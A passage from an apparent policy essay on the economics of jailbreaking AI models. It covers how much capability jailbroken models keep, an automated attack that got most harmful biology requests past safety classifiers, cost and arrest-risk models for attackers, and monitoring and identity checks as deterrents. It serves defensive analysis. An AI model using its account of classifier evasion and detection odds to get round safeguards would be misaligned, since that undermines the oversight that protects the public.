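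By 2026, jailbreaks were reducing stronger models' performance much less. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers, on five sets of biology questions at Anthropic. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking the questions and kept the best result, as a careful attacker would. The average loss was 33.1% for the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning effort. These two averages can be compared with each other, but not directly with the 92%, which was the worst single case.

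Most of the 28 jailbreaks no longer get past Anthropic's classifiers. The most worrying result comes from an automated attack that got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology requests past them, depending on the model, and reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%. Versions of the attack that were better at evading the classifiers did no more damage to the answers. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers stop counting on jailbreaks to weaken their strongest models.

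Long tasks may be an exception. In a preliminary test where the model had to carry out a biology task itself, jailbreaks reduced Opus 4.6's performance by an average of 40%. Small losses compound over many steps, just as unreliable links in an exploit chain make the whole chain more likely to fail.

Even then, a jailbreak doesn't always cause a large loss in performance. The best jailbreak from OpenAI's automated search lowered GPT-5.6's score on long hacking tasks only slightly, a jailbreak tax of 0.7%.

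The remaining errors cost some attackers far more than others. A fraudster finds out within hours whether a message fools people, but someone building a weapon may have to run an experiment to test each answer. If a fifth of the answers are wrong, an attacker gets one wrong answer for every four right ones. This adds about 13 cents to the cost of each correct answer if a failure costs 50 cents, and $1,250 if a failed experiment costs $5,000.

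An attacker who gets good answers must also be able to use them. OpenAI reports that the biosecurity organisation SecureBio thought GPT-5.6 could substantially help some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience, though it found important weaknesses in the model's judgement. The people who gain most from a jailbreak may therefore be those who already have much of what an attack requires.

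### Detection, identity checks and arrest

The risk of arrest can deter a fraudster more than the price does. Let s be the chance that one use leads to arrest and F what the arrest would cost the attacker, including lost income and freedom. The fraudster then needs

v > u + D/N + s × F.

If s is 0.1% and F is $500,000, the risk adds $500 to the cost of each use, more than the $200 the fraudster earns. A $10,000 jailbreak used 50 times adds $200 per use. But Florêncio and Herley treat the risk of arrest as negligible for internet criminals, who often live in another country. If s is one in 100,000, the risk adds only $5 per use.

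Identity checks can raise s. OpenAI reserves the most sensitive hacking and biological abilities of GPT-5.6 for users it has vetted. Individuals can apply for the hacking programme, while the biology programme is for organisations. Verified accounts then become worth stealing, and the price of dangerous help is the cost of a jailbreak or of getting into a verified account, whichever is lower. OpenAI requires individual members of the hacking programme to use extra account security. It also continues to monitor vetted users and blocks their most dangerous requests.

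Fear of punishment does little to deter people who expect to die in their own attack, but early detection can still stop them. If each exchange with the model has a probability q of alerting the developer, the chance of completing k exchanges unnoticed is (1 − q)^k. If q is 1%, someone who needs five exchanges has a 95% chance of going unnoticed, while a group that needs 200 has a 13% chance.

The response to an alert matters just as much. OpenAI's listed responses range from extra monitoring and stricter blocking to a ban. A banned group loses one account, which it may be able to replace for a few dollars, while a police investigation could end the project.

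Detection matters differently to skilled groups that break into one particular computer system, often for a state. Irregular's warning about failed attempts implies that such a group can risk only a few attempts, so it cares more about succeeding within them than about the cost of each one.

### Choosing a measure for each kind of harm

| Kind of harm | Most useful measure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
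| Fraud, extortion and other crime for profit | Price, both to find a jailbreak and to use it | Attackers give up when they lose money on average |
| Casual misuse, such as harassment | Success rate of a single attempt | Most people try once or twice and spend almost nothing |
| Hacking one closely watched target | Success rate within a few attempts | The attacker can pay but can't afford to fail often |
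| Mass-casualty weapons | Neither is enough | The most dangerous groups can pay, and one success is a catastrophe |

A developer can work out how high the price of a jailbreak has to be to deter crime. If attackers earn $200 per use and get 300 uses before a repair, counting everyone who shares the jailbreak, the price has to exceed $60,000. The developer could instead leave the price at $10,000 and repair the model before the fiftieth use.

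A price target does not prevent casual misuse when the model complies without a jailbreak, as GPT-OSS often did with the requests that were easiest to carry out. Developers should test such requests as ordinary users write them.

A price on jailbreaks can exclude most of the groups that want to carry out a mass-casualty attack and still leave most of the risk. Suppose there are 100 such groups. Ninety have little money and a 0.01% chance each of succeeding with a model's help, while ten are well funded and have a 1% chance each. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.109. A price that stops only the ninety poor groups lowers this to 0.1. It excludes 90% of the groups but removes about 8% of the risk, because most groups that can't afford the jailbreak can't afford the laboratory either.

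A low success rate isn't enough to stop a patient group, which can keep trying. Developers also need to detect these groups before they finish, and governments need to control the materials. Making jailbreaks hard to find helps with detection even when the search costs little. The $70 search in the earlier example of FAR.AI's method took 3,500 harmful requests. If each request had a 0.1% chance of leading investigators to the person who sent it, only 3% of such searches would finish undetected. Somebody who copies a finished prompt avoids that risk because they don't need to search.
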